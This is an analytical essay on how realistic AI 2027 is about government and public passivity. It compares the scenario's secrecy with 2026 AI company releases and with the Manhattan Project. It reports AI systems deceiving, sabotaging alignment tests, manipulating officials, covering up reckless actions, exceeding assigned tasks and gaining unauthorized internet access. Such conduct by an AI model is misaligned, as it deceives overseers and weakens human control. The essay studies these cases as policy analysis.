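# Realism of government and public passivity in AI 2027

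## What does AI 2027 say government and the public will do?

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story, with most events dated to the month. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 until its AI systems outdo people at every intellectual task. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published it in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them livelier, and the other authors are Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They worked forward one period at a time, then scrapped the result and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI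 to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that AI companies automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028.

AI 2027 forecasts politics as well as technology. In the scenario, a few hundred people know what OpenBrain has built, ten people cast the decisive votes, and Congress, the courts and voters get involved late. Vice President JD Vance has read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). AI 2027 is offered as a prediction, and its authors say they would not endorse many of the choices its characters make.

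### From the first protest to the leak

The political story begins in late 2026, when AI has started to take jobs and 10,000 people protest against it in Washington. In the same months, the Department of Defense begins to buy cyber, data-analysis and research work from OpenBrain. The contract is public, though OpenBrain does not draw attention to it. Officials add security rules to it in February 2027, use it to require clearances in May, and amend it in October so that they share in running the company. AI 2027 never has them ask Congress for a new law.

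In January 2027, OpenBrain's leaders decide not to release Agent-2, the successor to Agent-1. The safety team has found that Agent-2, if it escaped, might manage to copy itself onto outside servers and evade detection. The company cites such dangers as its reason, but AI 2027 puts the word "responsibly" in quotation marks when describing the decision, because the leaders mainly want to use Agent-2 for their own research. Only a small group, called the silo, knows everything the system can do. It includes 200 OpenBrain employees, ten of whom work on alignment (making an AI system's goals match those its developers intend), and 50 government officials. Fifteen of the officials are from the White House, and the rest are from the Departments of Defense and Energy, the federal cybersecurity agency and the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. The silo includes no legislators or judges.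 Several of the people on the project are spying for China.

OpenBrain briefs the government in February, partly out of prudence, since the executive branch is by then "basically the only actor that can stop them". AI 2027 argues in a footnote that Congress and the courts can't because both are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too far out of the loop. This defense is short given how much of the story depends on the premise.

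The briefing moves AI from fifth to second among the administration's priorities, and someone raises the possibility of nationalizing OpenBrain. A staffer sets out the options in a memo. The President defers to advisers from the technology industry, who warn against killing "the goose that lays the golden eggs", and settles for stricter security terms. Chinese agents then steal Agent-2. The President orders retaliatory cyberattacks, both countries move forces around Taiwan, and military and intelligence personnel join OpenBrain's security team. AI 2027 describes no response from Congress or the public to any of this. In China, by contrast, the General Secretary began to nationalize AI research in mid-2026.

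By May the President has seen an early version of Agent-3, and his advisers agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as people across most intellectual work, is probably imminent. Academics, journalists and most politicians still underestimate the pace, partly because few of them have access to the newest systems and partly because the idea sounds like science fiction. The contract now requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. Some foreigners, people with suspect politics and AI safety sympathizers lose their posts or their influence, the sympathizers because those in charge fear they might become whistleblowers. AI 2027 therefore gives a reason for employees' silence before the leak, which comes five months later. British officials learn nothing either, because OpenBrain had promised to show them its models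 before deployment but defined deployment as release to outsiders.

In July, OpenBrain's rivals, which are falling behind, lobby for immediate regulation but fail because the President already backs OpenBrain. OpenBrain then makes the first large disclosure, announcing that it has achieved AGI, and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3 that still outperforms the typical OpenBrain employee. Hiring of new programmers nearly stops. One in ten Americans, most of them young, considers an AI a close friend. Only 25% of the public approve of OpenBrain, while 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure, and public debate about what has happened is confused.

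White House officials know in August how unpopular AI is. They offer job training and unemployment insurance, point to the booming stock market, and return to the race with China. They wiretap OpenBrain's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. They draw up a plan to seize trailing companies' data centers for OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defense. They also ask the Pentagon for a plan to bomb Chinese data centers. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI system escapes human control. Diplomats discuss an arms-control treaty, but Chinese overtures produce no agreement.

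In September, OpenBrain researchers find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. Adding random noise to the system improves its results on some alignment tasks, as if it had been sabotaging them, and probes of its internal activity keep flagging deception and takeover. The alignment researchers circulate a memo, and the safety team asks the company's leaders to stop using Agent-4. The leaders listen but keep using it, because the evidence is circumstantial and the leading Chinese company is two months behind.

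A whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times* in October, and the public first learns of Agent-4. Members of Congress subpoena officials, executives and alignment researchers. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The administration, by now afraid of both the technology and OpenBrain's power, expands its contract with the company to create the Oversight Committee, a joint body of company leaders and government officials. It considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs down when employees protest. Officials then tell the public that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has fixed this.

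### Two votes of six to four

AI 2027 splits into two endings when the Oversight Committee votes on whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. Only two members' votes separate an ending in which humanity keeps control of its future from one in which an AI system kills almost everyone in 2030. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fear of misalignment. But the leak, the subpoenas and the polling come before the split and are the same in both endings, so public anger in the scenario can help tip a close vote but isn't enough to settle it.

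After the vote in the race ending, OpenBrain's leaders announce extra safety measures and apply quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. In November the Chinese leader, who has heard his own experts argue that AI is misaligned, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. Most Americans favor negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees. Opposition fades over the following months, but by then the most powerful members of Congress and the cabinet are taking daily advice from Agent-5, which manipulates them. That later calm depends on superhuman persuasion, so it is weak evidence of how today's institutions would behave without it.

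The public stays more vocal in the slowdown ending. Some people want AI shut down, others want to race faster, and they cannot agree on a complaint, but the public mood turns against AI. AI tops Gallup's poll on the country's most important problem. The authors have since counted this forecast of public concern as their biggest error. Congress passes a few relief payments for displaced workers, similar to those during the COVID pandemic. AI 2027 mentions no other legislation from these months.

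In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five leading rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. The rivals' leaders accept token payments and do not sue, and in return they and much of their staff join the merged project. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a footnote that this cooperation makes the merger politically and legally possible. In an earlier footnote, they call the same step a "political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resist.

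AI 2027 then describes the 2028 presidential election. By March, AI is voters' top concern, and most want it to stop. The Vice President runs for president on having kept OpenBrain from building dangerous superintelligence. The Oversight Committee gives both major parties equal help from its AI, partly because some of its members might otherwise blow the whistle and partly because it expects Congress, the courts and the public to react badly to favoritism. In May it releases a smaller version of its superhuman system with secret instructions to improve public feeling about AI. When voters ask who controls the AI, the Vice President alludes to a group of experts. His opponent wants Congress in charge, but he replies that Congress would be too slow. The public is "mostly mollified", and he wins easily after a popular treaty with China.

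The two endings of AI 2027 deserve different weight as forecasts. The authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. The quiet merger and the relief payments are in the slowdown ending, so they are part of a scenario written to reach a chosen outcome.

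### How passive are they?

"Passivity" only partly describes the government and public in AI 2027. The executive branch is busy all year with wiretaps, cyberattacks, employee vetting and war planning. But its senior members don't challenge the direction of OpenBrain's research before October, because they see China as the greater danger. The public is hostile well before the leak, as the July approval figures show, and the reaction afterward is about as large as a reaction to a technology could be.

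In AI 2027, the government and the public react after most of the important decisions have been made. By October 2027, OpenBrain's leaders have withheld Agent-2, the President has declined to nationalize, managers have sidelined the likely whistleblowers, and Agent-4 already handles the company's cybersecurity. The only decision left is whether to keep using Agent-4, and the government gives it to a committee that includes the company's own leaders. AI 2027 doesn't say what becomes of the subpoenas. OpenBrain's employees have more effect than voters, because their protests save the chief executive's job within weeks, while voters get no direct say until November 2028.

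Even this late reaction depends on some luck. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught Agent-4, in which case there would have been no such memo to leak.

### Four things a company can keep secret

What outsiders don't know about OpenBrain's project changes over time. A company can admit that a system exists while hiding what it can do, or describe its abilities without mentioning worrying test results.

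| What is secret | In the scenario | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| A system's existence | OpenBrain has Agent-4 by September 2027 | The leak reveals it about a month later |
| Its abilities | Only the silo knows everything Agent-2 can do in January | Rivals release systems approaching that level in July; Agent-3-mini shows part of what Agent-3 can do |
| Its warning signs | Researchers find evidence against Agent-4 in September | The memo comes out in October; in the race ending, later warnings stay inside the company |
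| The decisions about it | Officials debate nationalization, order wiretaps and plan for war | The public knows of some government oversight but little about who exercises it |

Of these secrets, Agent-4's existence is kept for the shortest time and matters least to the story. Little would change if OpenBrain had announced Agent-4 in September with a vague description. The gap in abilities matters more. It lasts about six months for Agent-2, and it becomes more important as research speeds up, because by September OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. Decisions are the best-kept secret. Even in the slowdown ending, a year after the leak, the Vice President can run for office without explaining who sits on the committee. Evidence that companies announce their models promptly would therefore count against only part of the scenario, and so would evidence that employees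 leak, unless they also leak the warnings and the decisions.

### The calendar and the assumptions

The forecasts behind AI 2027 have moved both later and earlier since its publication. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI as 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. The forecasts then shortened, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for when a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than give up AI for programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that many forecasters revised their views again in November 2026 after a report by the research organization METR. Later that month, Kokotajlo debated the researcher Ege Erdil on Patel's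 podcast. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo puts above 50% the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and that he expects superintelligence in 2027.

The politics of AI 2027 would change if AI progressed more slowly than the scenario assumes. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found measurable progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They calculated that at that rate, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A presidential election would then fall in the middle of it, instead of a year after the leak. They have since raised the 65% figure to about 75%, and the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a range of 70–90%, so the delay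 may be smaller.

That update also makes explicit that the project's forecasts now hold only if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Government restraint has become a condition of the dates, so the dates cannot serve as evidence for it. The political story has to stand on its own assumptions:

- OpenBrain's leaders keep their strongest system for internal use, and gain more from doing so than from selling it.
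- A silo of about 250 people, several of them foreign spies, hides the system's full abilities from the public for months.
- No employee exposes the project before October 2027, although the alignment researchers are alarmed and most people dislike the company.
- After the exposure, the government joins in managing the project and does not halt it.
- Congress investigates and pays relief, but passes no law that binds OpenBrain in time.
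- No court or foreign regulator stops the work, and rival companies accept a forced merger without suing.
- Disapproval of AI stays broad but politically weak until the leak, and the backlash afterward leaves the decision with the Oversight Committee.
- The President refuses to nationalize early, then gains control by contract and by agreement with the companies' leaders.

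## Would a company keep its strongest system from the public?

OpenBrain never releases Agent-2. From late 2026 until July 2027, the best its customers can buy is Agent-1 or a cheaper variant, while its own researchers move on to Agent-2 in January and Agent-3 in March. Some of that delay is ordinary. *AI 2027* notes in a footnote that companies often need a few months to turn internal results into a release, partly because they first test whether the system can be made to misbehave (red teaming). It adds that Agent-2 is still improving with further training, so OpenBrain has no particular reason to release it yet. It is harder to say whether a company with investors to please and rivals behind it would hold a system back for longer than it has to.

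### The pressure to release

Max Harms thinks a company would hurt itself by keeping its strongest system from the public. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, he shares the scenario's fear of what AI will do but disagrees with how it depicts companies. He argues that companies have to release models to attract researchers and investors and to keep their share prices up. He sees no reason for this to change in 2027, even if AI systems do much of the development by then. He also thinks secrets would be hard to keep, because employees and chief executives love to talk about success, and researchers change jobs, publish results and chat at parties. He therefore expects the scenario's Agent-2 to be more of an "open secret", as OpenAI's rumored "Strawberry" project was in 2024, with competitors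 training similar systems less than two months behind.

Harms's timeline is closer to the scenario's than this suggests. He expects models at Agent-2's level to reach the market in May 2027 and allows that OpenAI might have had one internally since January. That would be a gap of four months, compared with about six in AI 2027. Competition explains much of the difference. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind it. In Harms's version, OpenAI can keep quiet about its model only until Google DeepMind has a comparable one ready, and then it opens access to draw attention away from its rival.

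OpenBrain responds to the same pressure in *AI 2027*. It releases Agent-1 after several competitors match its previous model, Agent-1-mini when others again seem to be catching up, and Agent-3-mini after rivals launch systems close to what it had in January. How long OpenBrain can withhold a system therefore depends mainly on how far ahead it is. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied to critics of *AI 2027* that most industries have a technological leader and that, in an intelligence explosion, even a small lead in time becomes a big gap in capabilities. That may be right about the size of the gap, but it doesn't answer Harms's point about how long the gap lasts. A company two months ahead would face pressure to launch after two months, however much its researchers had achieved by then. This pressure exists only if at least one rival would rather sell its best system than keep it for research.

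In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, published in April 2025, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that very fast progress slows itself down, because nimble startups turn into corporate service providers, customers use computing power that could have gone to research, and society pushes back. He anticipates the objection that in AI 2027 most of the important work happens before the public uses its results. He replies that technology companies are betting money, and governments regulatory support, on predictions about AI. As the sums grow, so does the need to justify them, and he thinks only fast, successful deployment can do that.

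### Could private demonstrations pay for a year?

Kokotajlo and colleagues agreed that Leicht's effects are real and important. But they expected the intelligence explosion to take only about a year, and they thought private demonstrations to investors would keep the money coming for that long. Their example was Safe Superintelligence, a startup co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which had a $30 billion valuation without having made a product. They claimed only that companies would have "more latitude to decide what to release and what to keep quiet", not that development would be completely secret.

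The example shows that investors will back a company with nothing to sell, but it is weak evidence that they would fund one on OpenBrain's scale. A valuation is what investors think a whole company is worth, and they usually invest only a small part of that amount. OpenBrain's computing costs $40 billion in 2026 alone, more than Safe Superintelligence is worth. Anthropic's fundraising in February 2026 is a better comparison. The company raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, so investors will put up sums close to OpenBrain's yearly computing bill. But Anthropic already had a fast-selling product. As the AI Futures Project noted, Anthropic said in its funding announcement that Claude Code, its programming tool, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after release. This supports Leicht's view of what investors want to see.

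A better defense of the scenario than the original one is that OpenBrain withholds its newest system but keeps selling older ones. Its 2026 revenue is $35 billion, enough to cover seven-eighths of its computing costs, so it needs investors mainly to grow rather than to keep running. Competition is again the weak point, because customers will pay for Agent-1 only until somebody sells them something better. The defense also depends on the intelligence explosion taking about a year. At the slower pace that Lifland and Kokotajlo measured for 2025, it would take about a year and a half, and investors would have to rely on demonstrations for longer.

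A company also has commercial reasons to hold back. Researchers can't use chips that are serving customers, so the competition for computing power that Leicht says slows progress is also a reason not to launch. Releasing a model also helps rivals, because they can train their own systems on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic faced both problems but still released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It warned that demand might exceed its capacity and planned to remove the model from standard subscriptions after two weeks. It also redirected requests that looked like distillation to an older model.

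### Fifteen weeks with Claude Mythos

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the closest real parallel to Agent-2. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a public report on the model's abilities and risks, the company then held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use the model widely, the first time it had done so. Tests showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced the model and said it would not make it generally available. Instead, it offered a limited group of partners access for defensive cybersecurity only, through a program called Project Glasswing.

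| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since staff got access |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic gives its staff an early version of Mythos Preview | 0 |
| April 7 | It announces the model and opens it to selected partners | 42 |
| June 9 | It releases Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone | 105 |
| June 12 | It suspends Fable 5 after the US government imposes export controls | 108 |
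| July 1 | It restores access | 127 |

Nine weeks passed between the announcement and the public release of a comparable model, or 15 weeks counting from the first internal use. Nolan (2026) reported the release that day in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. The interruption of about three weeks that followed was not the company's choice. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government's order barred foreign nationals from the model, and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The announced model's existence wasn't fully secret even before the announcement. *Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Build Fast with AI, dates an accidental leak to March 26.

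This was unusual for the industry. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, called the model the first that a company had initially withheld from the public entirely since OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, also described the decision as a departure from earlier practice. Some outsiders approved, including the software developer Simon Willison (2026), who agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the software industry needed time to prepare.

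Up to a point, Anthropic did what OpenBrain does. It built a model much stronger than any it sold, cited the danger as its reason for not selling it, and kept using it. Its staff came to use the model "quite broadly", often with less frequent human involvement than earlier models had, according to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. No rule forced the decision. Anthropic stated that its own safety commitments, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold the model. A company that withholds a system voluntarily is equally free to release it or keep it for longer.

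But OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to a few dozen officials, whereas Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a coalition that included Google and Microsoft, which build competing models, and backed the program with $100 million in usage credits. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced that selected customers could also get it through Amazon's cloud service from the first day. OpenBrain later keeps Agent-3 and sells the public a weaker model, Agent-3-mini, whereas Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, is the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price. Fable's safeguards pass most questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model, but more than 95% of sessions never trigger them. Anthropic said its priority was to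 release Fable safely as soon as it could, even if that meant blocking harmless requests, which is how Harms expects a company to behave.

We can learn less from this case about OpenBrain's real motive, which is to speed up its own research. In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not compress two years of AI progress into one, though it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. By the conversion in AI 2027, doubling the pace of overall progress takes roughly a fourfold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress, which OpenBrain gets from Agent-3 in March 2027. So Anthropic probably had less to gain from keeping its model to itself than OpenBrain has by then. The trade-off between selling a system and using it for research is still untested at the speeds the scenario describes.

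Those speeds also increase how much progress fits into a normal delay. Agent-2 triples OpenBrain's pace of algorithmic progress, so 15 weeks would contain about ten months of ordinary progress. At the pace OpenBrain reaches with Agent-4, 15 weeks would contain 15 years' worth, if that pace lasted. A company could keep to the release schedule that Anthropic followed in 2026, with no intention of hiding anything, and still leave the public as far behind as the scenario does. This is the best argument for the scenario's gap in abilities, and it doesn't depend on closed-door demonstrations or OpenBrain's motives.

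### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI withheld models in 2026 for a different reason: some of them misbehaved. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 20, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model that OpenAI had trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to it and used what it had learned to design new tests.

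On August 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the news alongside new security rules, which followed a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Under the rules, monitoring software should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they have to stop the training run or test immediately. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that a significant number of other workloads would stay paused until OpenAI had moved them to upgraded environments, starting with safety and alignment research.

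In November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

Between these dates OpenAI was releasing models quickly. It launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and it planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Staff had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. In tests, however, it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated,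 and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which drew on a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI gave up a planned launch in the middle of a race because of warning signs. In the scenario, OpenBrain's leaders see comparable signs in Agent-4 and keep using it. The two decisions aren't quite the same, though, because shelving a product doesn't by itself end its use inside the company, and internal use is what matters in the scenario. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases and offering some models to selected partners first, but that neither was stopping.

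OpenAI also showed off a model without selling it. On October 6 it posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three of them a day later, Retraction Watch reported that month. Kokotajlo and colleagues had imagined private demonstrations, but this one was public. It supports Harms's view that companies can't resist talking about success, but it weakens his claim that they must release models to attract talent and investors, because published results can also help attract both.

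### What the companies kept secret

Companies have been worse at hiding the existence of a strong new system than at keeping their other secrets. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff began using it, and OpenAI has spoken openly about models it hasn't released. The record is biased, because it can't include models that nobody has disclosed. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a leading company would say nothing about a system like Agent-2 for six months.

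The evidence on abilities is more mixed, because people can read about a system they can't use. Anthropic published more than 200 pages on Mythos Preview in April, including test scores and examples of its work, so specialists knew far more about it than outsiders know about Agent-2. Everyone else had to rely on the company's account for nine weeks, until Fable 5 came out, and most people still can't use the strongest hacking and biology skills of its successors. In AI 2027, lack of access leads journalists and politicians to underestimate AI, and published scores only partly make up for that. The gap had not closed by November 24, when Axios reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. The record therefore supports a lasting gap between what companies have and what the public can use, but not OpenBrain's near-total silence about it.

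The companies' openness about warning signs is the clearest departure from the scenario, in which OpenBrain's leaders disclose none before the memo leak. Anthropic reported that early versions of Mythos Preview took reckless actions and, in rare cases, seemed to cover them up. OpenAI disclosed its model's failures in July, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that its unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios.

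These disclosures had limits. Outsiders can't tell from Altman's phrase which models misbehaved or how badly. OpenAI described the July failures after it had paused access and begun to fix the problem, when the news was easiest to give. Anthropic redacted some passages of its published report on the risks of Mythos Preview, though technical staff could read them and it promised to show them to some outside reviewers. None of these companies had to disclose that its most valuable system might be working against it while it still wanted to use that system. OpenBrain faces that choice in September 2027, and a company's candor about smaller problems is only modest evidence of what it would do in that position.

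The companies made their decisions in private. The public heard about the August pause after it had happened, and about Mythos Preview after Anthropic had decided who would get it. Outsiders could object to the results but had no part in the decisions. In this respect, the events of 2026 fit the scenario well, although both companies were much more open than OpenBrain.

### Everything but the model weights

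Kokotajlo and colleagues have since proposed a remedy. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, and Kokotajlo told Axios that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights" so that outside groups can "check the AI company's homework". Weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model.

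The proposal separates releasing a system from disclosing information about it, which arguments about release tend to conflate. A company could keep a dangerous system off the market, as Anthropic did in April, while telling outsiders what the system can do, what went wrong in testing and who decided to keep using it. Under such a rule, OpenBrain could still withhold Agent-2, but it could no longer limit knowledge of the system's capabilities to a small group. Rivals would learn from the disclosures too, because test results help them identify successful research directions and raise money to pursue them. The leading company would give up part of its lead by complying, so it has the least reason to volunteer. The plan therefore relies on an international agreement under which companies in several countries would move slowly together instead of racing in secret.

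## How long have large secret technology programs stayed secret?

OpenBrain needs to keep its secrets for only about six months, and governments have kept far larger projects secret for years. Whether a company could keep its secrets even that long depends on why those projects stayed secret and how secret they really were.

### An open secret with half a million workers

The US Army set up an organization in June 1942 for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Officials hid the project's purpose from the public until August 6, 1945, when President Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Alex Wellerstein (2013), a historian of nuclear secrecy, uses a once-secret personnel report to put the peak workforce at 125,310 in mid-1944. But turnover was high. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, about a fifth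 of the construction workers left every month. Wellerstein therefore estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, or roughly one American in 250. The true number could be lower, because some people may have been hired more than once. Even so, several hundred thousand former employees were living around the country before the war ended.

Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, a review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, reports Wellerstein's guess that perhaps 1% of Manhattan Project employees knew the goal was an atomic weapon. At the project's peak, that would be about 1,250 people, five times as many as in the scenario's silo.

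General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes the rules. Employees got only the information they needed for their jobs, and they worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. Managers split up blueprints so that no one could tell much from a single sheet, and divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Officials gave workers at one uranium plant in Tennessee a plausible but false account of what they were producing.

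These rules slowed the work. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the project could have had the bomb 18 months earlier without them. Edward Condon left the Los Alamos laboratory after about a month because he found the policy so depressing. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Groves that scientists had to talk across specialties if he wanted progress. Oppenheimer got his way, and division leaders there shared their problems and results at regular meetings, so the people who understood the bomb best worked under the loosest rules.

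Information often leaked from the Manhattan Project. According to the project's declassified official history, cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, investigators handled more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, as well as about 100 suspected cases of espionage. Most of the leaks were careless talk. In 1943 agents looked into several Protestant clergymen in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The official history attributes employees' discretion mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front.

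The press mostly cooperated in keeping the Manhattan Project secret. On June 28, 1943, the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium, plutonium and several other substances. The office could not fine anyone who refused. Security staff checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for disclosures and found some. Late that year a *Washington Post* columnist wrote that a Senate committee was about to investigate a "half-a-billion dollar" War Department project in Washington State. Newspapers in Tennessee quoted a general who said a plant in the state might be making the weapon to end the war. Censors got both stories withdrawn before they spread widely.

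*The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) ranks a March 1944 article in the *Cleveland Press* as the worst leak. John Raper, a columnist on vacation in New Mexico, described a guarded "mystery city" called Los Alamos, named Oppenheimer as its head and reported that people nearby had heard huge explosions. He repeated local guesses that the scientists were working on chemical weapons or on a beam to stop aircraft engines. Groves kept the story from spreading and had censors stop a follow-up in *Time*. He also considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but Raper was in his sixties. Germany and Japan seem to have made no use of the article, and Wellerstein thinks luck helped the project a good deal.

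Outsiders could therefore learn that the project existed, and some guessed more. History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* quotes Wellerstein as saying that the Army's work on an atomic super-weapon was something of an "open secret" in Washington. Harms expects Agent-2 to be an "open secret" too. But the rumor had little political effect in 1945, because people who had heard it could not tell whether the weapon would work, how soon it would be ready or who would decide to use it. Officials disclosed much of this only after using the bomb. On August 12, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the government released the Smyth Report, a general technical history. Even physicists on the project learned from it what their colleagues elsewhere had done.

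### Moscow knew before Congress

The Soviet Union learned about the bomb long before most American officials did. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, Britain decided to begin bomb research in 1941, and an informant in the British civil service told the Soviets within days. By February 1943, American agents knew that the Soviets were also getting information from the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them to keep them under observation. A year later, a Soviet agent was collecting technical information from employees of the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago.

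The spies at Los Alamos did the most damage. *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021) names Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Historians identified Seborer only in 2019. Groves's staff read mail and listened to telephone calls but caught no spies at Los Alamos, according to *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015). They didn't know they had failed, and a 1944 page of the official history, quoted in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014), records the belief that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out. Project leaders had expected a large German espionage effort but found no evidence of one during the war.

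Congress funded the atomic bomb without knowing it. In late 1942 Vannevar Bush, who led the government's wartime research, asked President Roosevelt for about $400 million to move from studying a bomb to building one. Bush warned that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" (quoted in Wellerstein 2011, *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*). He also doubted that any committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction. Most politicians in *AI 2027* react to the idea of AGI in the same way. Roosevelt agreed to keep the request from the committees, and the money came from funds Congress had voted for the Army Corps of Engineers and for a budget line called "Expediting Production".

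By early 1944 the project needed too much money for this, at least $600 million for the next fiscal year. On February 18, Bush, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall briefed House Speaker Sam Rayburn and the House leaders of both parties. Four senators heard the same account in June. The seven legislators promised to get the money through without a discussion. Catie Edmondson, who covers Congress for the *New York Times*, later read the floor debates and found that nobody had asked about the item. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, she also retells Rayburn's story of catching one of the seven talking to a reporter and guessing what he had said. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter didn't.

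The two legislators who came closest to finding out about the Manhattan Project were looking for waste. One was Harry Truman, then a senator, who led a committee that examined war spending and noticed how much was going to "Expediting Production". According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he asked Stimson for an explanation and got none. His committee also decided to visit Hanford, but the War Department refused, and Truman dropped the matter. He had still learned roughly what the project was for, and Wellerstein notes that he told a constituent about it. He got an official explanation only after Roosevelt's death made him president in April 1945.

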